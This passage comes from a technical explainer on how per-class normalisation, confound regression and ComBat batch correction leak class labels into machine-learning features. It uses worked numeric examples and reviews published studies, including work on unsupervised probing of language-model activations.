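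Keeping the raw column next to the normalised one is worse, because together they reveal the class even when the normalised column alone doesn't. In the bell-shaped blood pressure example, *Z* alone reveals nothing, but both classes have a standard deviation of 10, so *X* − 10*Z* equals the class mean. A patient with a pressure of 135 and a normalised value of 1.5 gives 135 − 15 = 120, the healthy mean. A sick patient with the same pressure has a normalised value of −0.5, which gives 140, the sick mean. Nobody has to know the means beforehand, because a plot of *Z* against *X* shows two parallel lines, one per class. If the standard deviations differ, the lines cross, and only a patient exactly at the crossing point is ambiguous.

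Another column may still contain information about the raw values. For example, a team might normalise height and weight by class but keep a body mass index calculated from the raw figures. The index still depends on each row's original height and weight, and the relationship between the three columns differs by class.

Exact relations between features can also give the class away when no raw column remains. Suppose a table has two cell counts and their total, so *X*₃ = *X*₁ + *X*₂. The means cancel after normalisation, and what remains is

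*Z*₃ = (*σ*₁/*σ*₃) *Z*₁ + (*σ*₂/*σ*₃) *Z*₂

with the standard deviations of the row's own class. Let the counts vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 in class A and of 4 and 3 in class B. The total has a standard deviation of 5 in both. The relation is then *Z*₃ = 0.6*Z*₁ + 0.8*Z*₂ in class A and *Z*₃ = 0.8*Z*₁ + 0.6*Z*₂ in class B. A row with *Z*₁ = 1 and *Z*₂ = 0 has a normalised total of 0.6 if it belongs to A and 0.8 if it belongs to B. Only rows with *Z*₁ = *Z*₂ fit both equations.

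If all three counts follow bell curves closely enough, no single column reveals anything about the class. If a pipeline subtracts the class means without dividing, the total still equals the sum in both classes, so this leak doesn't occur. Percentages that add up to 100 can leak the class in the same way as totals, unless there are only two of them. In that case, one normalised percentage is the negative of the other in every class, so the relation between them doesn't reveal the class.

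### Many features that each reveal a little

Many features that each barely favour one class can together reveal the class. Suppose each feature points to the right class 55% of the time, and mistakes in one feature are unrelated to mistakes in the others. A majority vote of 101 such features is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. Checking each column of a table separately can therefore miss a leak that reveals the class of nearly every row.

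Real features share some information, so the vote's accuracy rises more slowly as columns are added. If all 1,001 columns were copies of one measurement, it would stay at 55%. Gene activity and brain measurements lie between independent columns and exact copies, so the calculation gives an upper estimate for them.

Hamdan and colleagues found that the risk of leakage grows with the number of features. They simulated up to 100 features unrelated to the target and used confound regression to remove the target from each. When the features were skewed, with a long tail on one side, a random forest then explained about 23% of the target's variance. It explained none of the variance when the features were bell-shaped, as we would expect from the continuous calculation.

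Something similar may have happened in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, which used many features. The models did slightly better after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education from the data. Since removal should take away useful information, the researchers concluded that the procedure had leaked it back in. They inferred the leak from this small difference, so a harmless explanation such as information-reveal remains possible.

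### Normalising to hide a grouping

Some teams normalise by group to hide the group from a model. The location-and-scale result covers only one feature at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the group stays hidden when a model uses several. Suppose two features are bell-shaped at both of two hospitals, with a correlation of 0.8 at one and −0.8 at the other. Normalising by hospital gives each feature the same distribution at both hospitals, but checking whether a patient's two values are on the same side of zero still identifies the hospital about 80% of the time. This information was already in the data, and normalisation didn't remove it. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* found differences between sites in how features vary together in real brain scans.

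Research on language models includes a well-documented attempt to hide a grouping. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell true statements from false ones without training on labels, using only a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that one statement in each pair was true and the other false.

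But the statements also differ in their last word, which strongly affects the activations. To hide this effect, Burns and colleagues normalised the "Yes" statements and the "No" statements separately. They subtracted each group's mean and adjusted its scale, though they considered the scaling less essential. Afterwards, they wrote, the activations "no longer form two separate clusters". Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), then looked for a direction in the activations along which the two statements of a pair get opposite and confident answers. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% when the models were asked directly.

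The researchers had added the last word themselves and knew it for every statement, so there was no leak in the usual sense. The important question is whether the normalisation hid that word. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) describe the difference between the two groups as only "partly removed by normalisation". They used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No", and added an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each pair of statements. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs it sorted the pairs perfectly by the irrelevant word instead.

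This is surprising at first, because both statements in a pair end in the same irrelevant word, which shouldn't produce opposite answers. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) derived what remains after the normalisation. They assume that the model represents the label, the word and, in a separate direction, the combination of the two, and they cite earlier evidence that language models do this.

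In a toy version of the derivation, three numbers represent each statement. The first is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the third is the product of the first two. The mean is (1, 0, 0) for the "positive" statements and (−1, 0, 0) for the "negative" ones.

| Label | Word | Raw activations | After subtracting the label's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
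| Positive | Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Negative | Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Positive | Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| Negative | Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The first number is now 0 everywhere, and each of the other two has the same distribution in both groups. But comparing those two still reveals the label, because the statement is "positive" if they match and "negative" if they don't. Each number carries 0 bits about the label by itself, and together they carry 1 bit.

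The third number also explains what happened to CCS, which looks only for opposite and confident answers to the two statements in a pair. In a "Banana" pair, the number is 1 for the "positive" statement and −1 for the "negative" one, and in a "Shed" pair the signs are reversed. This meets CCS's criterion, but the answers depend on the irrelevant word. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the criterion as well as truth does.

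More normalisation can help if it uses the right groups. Laurito and colleagues first average the activations of the two statements in each pair. In the toy version this gives (0, 1, 0) for "Banana" pairs and (0, −1, 0) for "Shed" pairs, so a clustering algorithm can group the pairs by the irrelevant word without labels for it. They then normalise "positive" and "negative" statements separately within each cluster, which sets all three numbers to 0. A fourth number for whether the statement is true would remain. It averages to 0 within each pair, so it doesn't affect the clustering, and if half the reviews are positive, its mean is already 0 in every group.

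On reviews with distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with the language model Mistral-7B. A simpler method, which sorts pairs by the direction in which their differences vary most, improved from 0.51 to 0.81. A classifier trained on the correct answers reached 0.94. If the clustering misses a distraction, both the distraction and its combination with the label stay in the activations.

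## Which learning algorithms use the leaked class

The calculations so far describe the best possible classifier. A real model can perform much worse, and a linear classifier usually doesn't use the leak at all.

### Why linear classifiers miss the leak

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability *q* that the row belongs to class B. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The gradient gives the direction and size of each step, and for the weight on feature *j* it is

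(1/*n*) Σ (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) *z*<sub>ij</sub>

The sum runs over the *n* training rows, *z*<sub>ij</sub> is a row's normalised value, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for class B and 0 for class A. While all the weights are zero, every row has the same *q*, so the gradient becomes

(1/*n*) [ *q* × (sum of *z* over class A) − (1 − *q*) × (sum of *z* over class B) ]

Per-class normalisation gives every feature a mean of zero within each class, so both sums are zero and the weights never change. Starting from other weights doesn't help, because the error of logistic regression is a convex function of the weights, and any point with zero gradient therefore has the lowest possible error. The trained model gives every row the same probability, which is class B's share of the training data.

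*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a model's internal data, proves a more general result. If all the classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex measure of error. The converse also holds for the usual error measure of logistic regression. The proof of the first claim replaces every row with the mean of its class, which cannot raise a linear classifier's error. If the class means are equal, all the rows are then identical, so no classifier can beat a constant guess.

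This result is about what training finds, and a useful linear rule may still exist. In the gene example, the four normalised values are −1.22 (class B), −1 (A), 0.82 (B) and 1 (A). Guessing A above 0.9 and B below it is right for all of B and half of A, or 75% of patients if the classes are equally common. Logistic regression doesn't find this cutoff, because any weight that improves its predictions for the A patients at 1 worsens them by more for the A patients at −1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AUROC. A fitted logistic regression has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to equalise the means, but other linear scores may do better. Ranking the patients in the gene example by their normalised value gives an AUROC of 0.70.

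The guarantee also applies only to the rows used to compute the means. Suppose a team normalises a whole dataset by class and then holds out 20% of each class. If a class's training rows happen to average 0.01 on some feature, its held-out rows must average −0.04, because the two groups together average zero. Any difference between the class means in the training rows is reversed, and four times as large, in the held-out rows. A logistic regression that learns this difference will tend to score below 0.5 on the held-out rows.

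Extra columns can give a linear classifier access to the class. In the blood pressure example, a raw value *X* and a normalised value *Z* together gave *X* − 10*Z*, a linear score equal to the class mean. Turning each distinct value of *Z* into its own yes-or-no column also exposes the class. Adding the square of each feature doesn't, because standardised features have the same average square in every class. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended the *LEACE* proof to such cases, showing that a classifier that uses powers and products up to some degree learns nothing if the averages of all those terms match across classes. Per-class standardisation does not equalise the average products of two features or the average cubes, which are 0 in class A and −0.41 in class B of the gene example.

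When the class is a grouping correlated with the target, giving the groups the same feature means hides the class only in the dataset as a whole. He et al. studied chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube. They used *LEACE* to equalise the average features of patients with and without tubes, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

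### How other models separate the values

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests, each checking whether a feature is above some threshold. Three thresholds, at −1.11, −0.09 and 0.91, separate the four values in the gene example. The tree uses only the order of the values, so it can separate values 0.002 apart as easily as values 2 apart. A *random forest* averages many trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

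A *support vector machine* (SVM) with a radial kernel classifies a row mainly by the training rows closest to it. It can follow alternating values if the kernel's width is smaller than the gaps between them. The user sets this width directly or finds it with a search.

A neural network passes the features through *hidden units*, many of which compute something like max(0, *z* − *t*) for a learned threshold *t*. The derivation for linear classifiers doesn't apply to these units' outputs, because their means can differ between classes. With *t* = 0.9, the unit's average output is 0.05 in class A and 0 in class B, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the difference can be small at first. With *t* = 0, the averages are 0.50 and 0.49.

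### The confound regression experiments

Hamdan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how different models respond. They studied confound regression. When the unwanted variable, or *confound*, has two categories, this method subtracts each group's mean, because the best-fitting line through two groups passes through both means.

For most of their tests they used the target itself as the confound. A confound shares information with both the features and the target, and no other variable shares more with the target, so this gives the worst case for any dataset, even if its real confounds are unknown. For a yes-or-no target, regressing the target out of the features also amounts to normalising them by class. They fitted the regression on training rows, but applying it to the held-out rows required the held-out targets, so no one could achieve these scores on new cases.

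The first test was to predict whether a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. A decision tree limited to two levels had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after confound regression, even though the features had hardly changed (the median correlation between the old and new versions was 0.99). The tree trained after confound regression used different features from the first tree, and relied on tiny differences in just two of them.

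The improvement could have come from information-reveal, in which the regression uncovers a real pattern. To check, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the rows before the regression, so that no real pattern remained. The leak alone was enough for an almost perfect score. Confound regression raised the AUROC for the shuffled features from 0.52 to 0.98 in their 2022 preprint, and from 0.48 to 0.99 in the version published in 2023.

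The preprint also reports a model trained on the part that the regression subtracts, and describes the model's AUROC of 1.0 as direct evidence of leakage. This is weak evidence when the target is the confound, because the subtracted part is then just the class mean, which identifies the class in any dataset where the means differ.

**Yes-or-no features.** In a test on heart disease records, a decision tree had 117 nodes (questions and final answers) and an AUROC of 0.74 before confound regression. Afterwards it had five nodes and an AUROC of 0.99, close to the perfect score in the simulation with two swapped values.

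Hamdan and colleagues describe this as a task with two yes-or-no features from an electrocardiogram. But a tree on two such features can't have more than seven nodes, so the larger tree probably used the other heart features as well. The five-node tree has only two splits, which can be enough if a feature is 0 for nearly everyone, because one threshold then separates the zeros of the two classes.

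Hamdan and colleagues then ran the comparison on ten public datasets, five for classification and five for regression. They counted a rise only if the score was most probably higher by more than 0.05.

| Model | Datasets where the score rose |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 7 of 10 |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 5 of 10 |

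Logistic and linear regression did worse after confound regression, as the derivation predicts. Hamdan and colleagues found no leak through linear models but did not rule one out. They did not test gradient-boosted trees such as CatBoost, which are often used on tabular data. Boosted trees use the same kind of thresholds as a single decision tree, so they should be just as exposed to the leak.

**Skewed and uneven features.** Most of the large effects above depend on repeated values, but continuous features can leak too. In one simulation, a bell-shaped feature was unrelated to the class except for a few extreme values, high in one class and low in the other. Subtracting the class means raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.58. The gain remained when the test left out the extreme rows (0.48 to 0.57), because the extreme values had shifted the means subtracted from the other rows. The two-peak effect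 described earlier also appeared in a simplified version of a real house-price dataset.

Real confounds only partly match the target. Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounds whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and tested them with a random forest. The score rose in five of the ten datasets for at least one strength of confound. With shuffled features, the forest scored above chance on nine of the ten. The leak is easier to see in shuffled data because there is no real signal to lose. With the original features, lost signal can cancel out the gain from the leak.

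A leaked confound can't predict the target better than the confound itself does. In the simulation with the two-peaked feature, the grouping correlated at 0.71 with a numeric target, so it could explain at most half of the target's variance (0.71² = 0.50). A decision tree explained 29% before confound regression and 42% after. In another simulation, with 100 skewed features whose distributions differed between two groups, the variance explained by a random forest rose from none to 18% after confound regression.

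### Predicting ADHD from speech

The clinical example used recordings of 126 people, half of them with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 6,016 features of their speech. Many people with ADHD also have depression, and a diagnostic tool should respond to the ADHD. Hamdan and colleagues therefore removed four confounds: age, sex, education and the score on a depression questionnaire. A random forest gave these results:

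| Speech features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 |
| After removing all four confounds | 0.86 |
| After removing the depression score only | 0.91 |
| Shuffled, then removing the depression score | 0.84 |

The last row shows that the model could diagnose ADHD fairly well from features that no longer contained anything about each person's speech. The depression questionnaire score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, the score alone would give an AUROC of about 0.86. So a model that recovered most of the score from the processed features would get about 0.84 without using speech.

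Clinical researchers sometimes fit the regression only on healthy people, so that it doesn't remove effects of the illness. Fitting it this way did not prevent the leak. The AUROC was 0.83. With shuffled features, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

The speech features were continuous, so repeated values can't explain the result. The ten most important features in the forest changed completely after confound regression, and the distributions of the top two showed that subtraction had moved the groups apart. A decision tree using only those two features improved from 0.61 to 0.70. With only 126 people, the exact figures are uncertain, but the shuffled results are far above chance.

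Someone using such a model would have each new patient's depression score, so the high AUROC might well persist in practice. The harm is that the model would diagnose ADHD partly from depression, which its developers had tried to prevent.

### Why training settles on the tag

If a dataset contains both a class tag and a weaker real signal, a model could in principle use both. Decision trees tend to use only the tag, because at each step they choose the split that best separates the classes. If two splits on the tag classify nearly every row correctly, the real features can improve almost nothing.

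A similar thing happens in neural networks through the gradient. The factor (*q* − *y*) in the earlier formula is the model's current error on a row, and it multiplies the gradient for every feature. If a row belongs to class B and the model gives B a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5 in size. Once the model has learned the tag and gives B a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the row's effect on all the other weights is 50 times weaker. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this *gradient starvation*, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later proved that it is to be expected for certain kinds of training data. In an experiment in the 2018 paper that resembles leaking a class mean, the researchers brightened all the training pictures of dogs and darkened all those of cats. When they tested the network on unaltered pictures, they found that it had learned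 to classify by brightness alone.

Neural networks tend to learn easy cues, such as brightness, and ignore harder ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature with low values in one class and high values in the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in *k* bands needs *k* − 1.

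In one of their datasets, a simple feature predicted the class 95% of the time, while each of 49 features with seven alternating bands predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100%. Each image in another dataset combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Four large image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

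The tag left by per-class normalisation is usually harder to learn than an ordinary linear signal. The gene example has four alternating bands and the normalised 1-to-5 ratings have ten, so simplicity bias should favour a linear signal over either of them. Whether such a signal exists depends on what the team normalised. If they normalised every feature by the target, they removed all differences between the class means, and no linear signal is left. If they left some columns alone, or normalised by a grouping such as the hospital, a linear signal may survive and the network may learn it first.

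*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between two quantities, both in bits, and the preferred rule is the one with the smallest sum. The first is the length of the rule's description, estimated from how much data a network needs to learn it. The second is the uncertainty the rule leaves about each row, multiplied by the number of rows. Suppose a tag identifies the class perfectly but takes 1,800 more bits to describe than a weak real signal, which leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty per row. The tag becomes the preferred rule above 2,000 rows. If the real signal is stronger and leaves only 0.2 bits, the tag is preferred above 9,000 rows.

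Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort pictures of digits into low and high. Each picture also had a small watermark from a set of random patterns specific to its source, so a network could identify the source by memorising the patterns. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digit's shape, and with more data they switched to the watermark. Across all their experiments, including some with a colour cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The watermark is a good model of a batch tag because both are arbitrary and have to be memorised. If normalisation leaks a batch this way, collecting more data from the same batches could make a network more likely to use the leak.

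Other work shows that simplicity bias is common but not universal:

- *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found it in images of textures, where networks learned from a few coarse patterns although the many fine ones predicted better.
- *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) found an exception. A network learned a nonlinear feature and neglected a perfect linear one when the linear one lay in a direction to which its architecture responded weakly.
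- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the pictures of digits and vehicles and reports that networks do pay attention to the vehicle, when the analysis focuses on the top-ranked components of what they learn.

Mathematical proofs don't settle the matter either, because they cover only data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and a weak real signal doesn't meet that condition. For such separable data, Shah and colleagues, and later Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer depend mainly on the linear signal.

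### From decision trees to deep networks

Quirke and Belrose came closest to testing per-class normalisation in deep networks, although their question was whether networks can still learn to classify images once simple differences between the classes are gone. One of their methods, QLEACE, shifts and stretches the images of each class so that all classes have the same mean and the same covariances between pixels. This extends per-class standardisation to the relationships between features. For comparison, they used LEACE, which equalises only the means and applies the same transformation to every image, whatever its class.

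They measured difficulty by plotting the error on validation images against the number of training images and taking the area under the curve, so a lower score means easier learning. These are the scores for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| Network | Original images | One transformation for all classes | One transformation per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
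| LeNet, an early image network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, an image transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

The per-class transformation made the task much easier for ConvNeXt, although it was meant to make it harder. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". Their explanation is that the possible images fill a box, because pixel values have a fixed range. Each class's transformation distorts the box into a different shape, which a capable network can learn to recognise.

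The error of both modern networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the training data, then fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. Swin's score in the table is high because it includes this slow start. A short training run could therefore miss a leak that the network would learn to use with more training. Older designs can use the leak too, since normalising by class also backfired for plain networks with two or three layers on another image collection, CIFARNet.

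Two findings from the tree experiments also hold for deep networks. Equal class means do not stop a nonlinear model from finding the class, and processing that depends on the class can make a task easier than it was with the original data. Trees can use a gap of any size, but small gaps are harder for networks. To tell 0.998 from 1.000 with 88% confidence on each side, a network needs its score to rise by 4 over a distance of 0.002, which is a slope of 2,000. Networks can build up steep slopes over several layers, but common training methods that penalise large weights or add noise to the inputs make this harder.

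None of these experiments trained a deep network on a table whose columns had been standardised by class. The neural network in Hamdan and colleagues' study had a single hidden layer, and Quirke and Belrose used images. Shah and colleagues' simple feature was right 95% of the time, so it is also unknown whether a deep network would rely on an alternating tag or on a real linear signal that is right only 60% or 70% of the time. A normal-looking score from a deep network is therefore weak evidence that the data are free of the leak, and training a decision tree on the same columns is a quick second check.

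## Correcting for batches when classes are unevenly spread

A team can accidentally normalise by the target through batch correction, which adjusts for differences between batches, such as data from different laboratories or scanners.

Batches differ for reasons unrelated to the patients. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) note in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* that gene measurements vary with the technician, the supply of reagents and the time of day. Even two MRI scanners of the same make and settings can give different readings because of room temperature or electromagnetic noise. Leaving such differences in the data can invalidate a study's findings. In *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data*, Hui, Kong and Goh (2024) cite a retracted ovarian cancer study whose gene signatures came from uncorrected batch effects.

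### How ComBat works

ComBat is one of the best-known correction methods. W. Evan Johnson and two colleagues published it in 2007 for gene measurements, and other researchers first applied it to MRI in 2017, according to the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025). Carré, Battistella and colleagues (2022), in *AutoComBat*, give its model for one feature of a sample in batch *i*:

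*Y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*<sub>i</sub>*ε*

Here *α* is the feature's overall level and *ε* is random variation. *Xβ* is the effect of any *covariates*, which are known characteristics whose effects the team wants to keep, such as age, sex or the class. The batch adds a shift *γ*<sub>i</sub> and multiplies the random variation by a scale *δ*<sub>i</sub>. ComBat estimates all of these from the data and then computes a corrected value:

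*Y*\* = (*Y* − *α* − *Xβ* − *γ*<sub>i</sub>) / *δ*<sub>i</sub> + *α* + *Xβ*

Suppose a scanner reads 5 units too high and has a scale of 1.25. If a person's expected value is 100 and their reading is 115, ComBat subtracts 100 and 5, divides the remaining 10 by 1.25, and adds back the 100 to get 108.

Small batches give unreliable estimates of each feature's shift and scale, so ComBat pulls these estimates towards the values typical of the other features in that batch. Without this adjustment or covariates, ComBat would just standardise each feature by batch.

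### What happens when one batch holds most of the patients

ComBat treats any difference between batches as unwanted unless a covariate explains it. Suppose two hospitals each measure a protein in 100 people. Hospital 1 has 90 patients and 10 healthy controls, and hospital 2 has 10 patients and 90 controls. The protein averages 110 in patients and 100 in controls, and the hospitals measure it identically, so there is no batch effect to correct.

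The mean is 109 at hospital 1 and 101 at hospital 2. A correction that ignores the class moves both means to 105 by subtracting 4 from everyone at hospital 1 and adding 4 to everyone at hospital 2. Patients now average 106.8 and controls 103.2, so the correction has shrunk the real difference from 10 to 3.6. It would have removed the difference entirely if each hospital had held only one class.

The usual remedy is to give ComBat the class as a covariate. It then estimates the hospital difference by comparing patients with patients and controls with controls, and in this example the estimate is correctly zero. Other methods offer the same option, including Voom-SNM, which the microbial DNA study used. But including the class can create a class difference where none exists, and it can require knowing the class of every new patient.

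### How an error in one batch shifts a whole class

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, derived the false difference from a two-way model, in which each reading is the sum of an overall level, a class effect *β*, a batch effect *γ*<sub>i</sub> and random variation. Subtracting an estimate *g*<sub>i</sub> of the batch effect leaves

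*α* + *β* + (*γ*<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>i</sub>) + *ε*

The estimation error in brackets is the same for everyone in the batch, so if one class makes up most of that batch, the error shifts most of the class.

Suppose the two hospitals measure a second protein, which averages 100 in everybody. By chance, the 10 controls at hospital 1 average 98.

| Group | People | Mean before correction | Mean after correction |
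|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, hospital 1 | 90 | 100 | 101 |
| Controls, hospital 1 | 10 | 98 | 99 |
| Patients, hospital 2 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Controls, hospital 2 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Patients average the same at both hospitals, but controls average 2 units lower at hospital 1. The model weights the two comparisons equally here, so it estimates that hospital 1 reads 1 unit too low and adds 1 to everyone there. Patients averaged 0.2 more than controls before the correction and average 1.0 more after it, because a chance difference in ten controls raised the values of 90 patients by 1.

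In general, the correction adds this to the difference between classes A and B:

Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>)(*γ*<sub>i</sub> − *g*<sub>i</sub>)

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the share of class A that is in batch *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the share of class B. In the example this is (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.8. In a balanced design, where every batch has the same mix of classes, the shares are equal and the errors cancel.

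### Why more samples do not help

The error in each batch estimate shrinks as the batches grow, but a statistical test run on the corrected data assumes a margin of error that is too small from the start and shrinks just as fast.

Nygaard and colleagues measure the problem with an effective sample size. A batch with *n*<sub>A</sub> members of one class and *n*<sub>B</sub> of the other adds *n*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>) to it. Each hospital adds 9, for a total of 18. A test that ignores the hospitals treats the data as 100 patients and 100 controls, for which the same formula gives 50. The test therefore overestimates the information by a factor of 2.8, and a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 24%. With ten times as many people in every group, the effective sample sizes become 180 and 500, and the factor is still 2.8.

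To check this, Nygaard and colleagues replaced the data in the worked example from the manual of the software package that contains ComBat with random numbers. They kept the original layout of batches and classes and followed the instructions. The test then found far too many differences. They also simulated datasets of 12, 120 and 1,200 samples in two batches, with class ratios of 1:5 and 5:1, and added batch effects to 10% of the genes. The problem was no smaller with 1,200 samples. More samples help only if there are no batch effects, because ComBat then pulls its estimates towards zero.

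They also reanalysed an experiment that compared Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. The experiment had 34 samples treated with Copaxone and 11 with the generic, spread over 17 batches, and several batches contained only one of the two. After ComBat had corrected the data while preserving the treatment, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When the researchers left the data uncorrected and included the batch in the statistical model instead, only 11 genes did.

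The 2,011 genes come from the reanalysis, which prepared the data differently from the original study. The true number may be higher than 11, because such an unbalanced design can easily miss real differences, and analyses using other statistical models have found more.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), including ComBat co-developer Johnson, confirmed the problem in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*. They simulated 20,000 genes in the layout of a real bladder cancer study, where three of the five batches held only one class. A test meant to give 5% false positives gave 18.3%, close to the 16% predicted from the effective sample size. Of the 3,264 genes selected, 39% had no real difference. On the Copaxone data, their remedy, which accounts for the correlations that correction creates between samples, reduced the number of genes that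 appeared to differ from 1,928 to zero.

The inflation does not always occur. When the simulated batches differed strongly in scale, the false positive rate fell to about 3.5% because ComBat overestimated the random variation.

### From false differences to false accuracy

The same false differences can mislead a classifier. If a team corrects the whole dataset before holding rows out, the held-out rows contain the same shifts as the training rows. Each shift may be small, but a model can combine shifts across thousands of genes, like the votes described earlier.

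Soneson and colleagues simulated gene data with batch effects but no difference between the classes. They corrected the whole dataset with ComBat, set to preserve differences between the classes, and trained four kinds of classifier. On independent data, the classifiers were wrong about half the time, as expected. Cross-validation gave about the same error rate when the classes were evenly spread over the batches, but underestimated it when they were unevenly spread.

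When each batch held a single class, class and batch were the same variable, so ComBat could not preserve the class. The cross-validated error rate was then often far above 50%. Correction had made the class means equal over the whole dataset, which caused the same reversal described earlier for logistic regression.

When the simulated classes really differed and were not too unevenly spread across batches, correction still produced better classifiers, and cross-validation estimated their accuracy well.

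### Why preserving the target requires test labels

A team can fit ComBat on the training rows alone, but this doesn't solve the problem if the target is a covariate. ComBat's formula subtracts the target's effect, divides by the batch's scale and then adds the effect back. The net contribution of the target to the corrected value is

*Xβ* × (1 − 1/*δ*<sub>i</sub>)

A patient and a control with the same reading from the same scanner get the same corrected value only if the scale is exactly 1. If patients average 10 units more than controls and the scale is 1.25, the patient's corrected value is 2 units higher. To correct a new person's reading, the code needs the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

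In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences with neuroHarmonize, a version of ComBat. In their main experiment, models predicted people's ages from brain scans. To make age depend on the site, they took 118 people from each of four datasets with separate age ranges (19–26, 27–40, 41–60 and 61–79). For comparison, they took 788 people from three datasets and balanced the ages so that age did not depend on the site.

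They compared five schemes. The errors are averages in years.

| Scheme | How it corrects the data | Error when age depends on site | Error when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmonised | No correction | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| Whole-data harmonisation | Fits on all rows, preserving age | 3.82 | 6.03 |
| Test target leakage | Fits on training rows, then uses the test ages to correct the test rows | 4.28 | 6.15 |
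| No target | Fits on training rows, ignoring age | 15.93 | 6.04 |
| PrettYharmonize | Fits on training rows, then tries a range of possible ages for each test row | 4.12 | 6.31 |

When age depended on the site, correcting for site without accounting for age removed so much of the age signal that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. The two schemes that used the ages of people in the test set cut the error by about two years, but they could not work for a person whose age was unknown. When age did not depend on the site, correction made little difference.

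Nieto and colleagues attribute the improvement in the two leaky schemes to the leak. It could also come from the dataset labels, because ComBat must be given the dataset each scan came from, and here the dataset alone is very informative about age. The standard deviations of age within the four datasets were 1.6, 4.0, 6.1 and 5.0 years. Always guessing the dataset's average age, without looking at the scan, would give an average error of at most 4.2 years, and about 3.5 if the ages were fairly evenly spread. None of the five schemes clearly beats that guess, so PrettYharmonize's error of 4.12 years does not show that it predicts age from the brain better than the uncorrected model does.

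The sex classification experiment used two datasets, one with 5% women and the other with 95%. The model reached an AUROC of 0.97 without correction. The two leaky schemes and PrettYharmonize scored 0.97 or 0.98, while the scheme that ignored the target scored 0.70. Nieto and colleagues suggest that sex is so visible in brain scans that harmonisation could improve the score very little. Guessing from the dataset alone would give 0.95. When every dataset was half women, all five schemes scored between 0.91 and 0.92, which suggests that the higher scores came partly from recognising the dataset.

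### How PrettYharmonize avoids the test labels

PrettYharmonize, which Nieto and colleagues developed, uses the fact that ComBat's output depends on the label it receives. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it works as follows:

1. Fit ComBat on part of the training data, using the true diagnoses, and train a first model on the corrected rows.
2. Correct each remaining training row twice, once as if the person were a patient and once as if the person were healthy.
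3. Let the first model make a prediction from each version.
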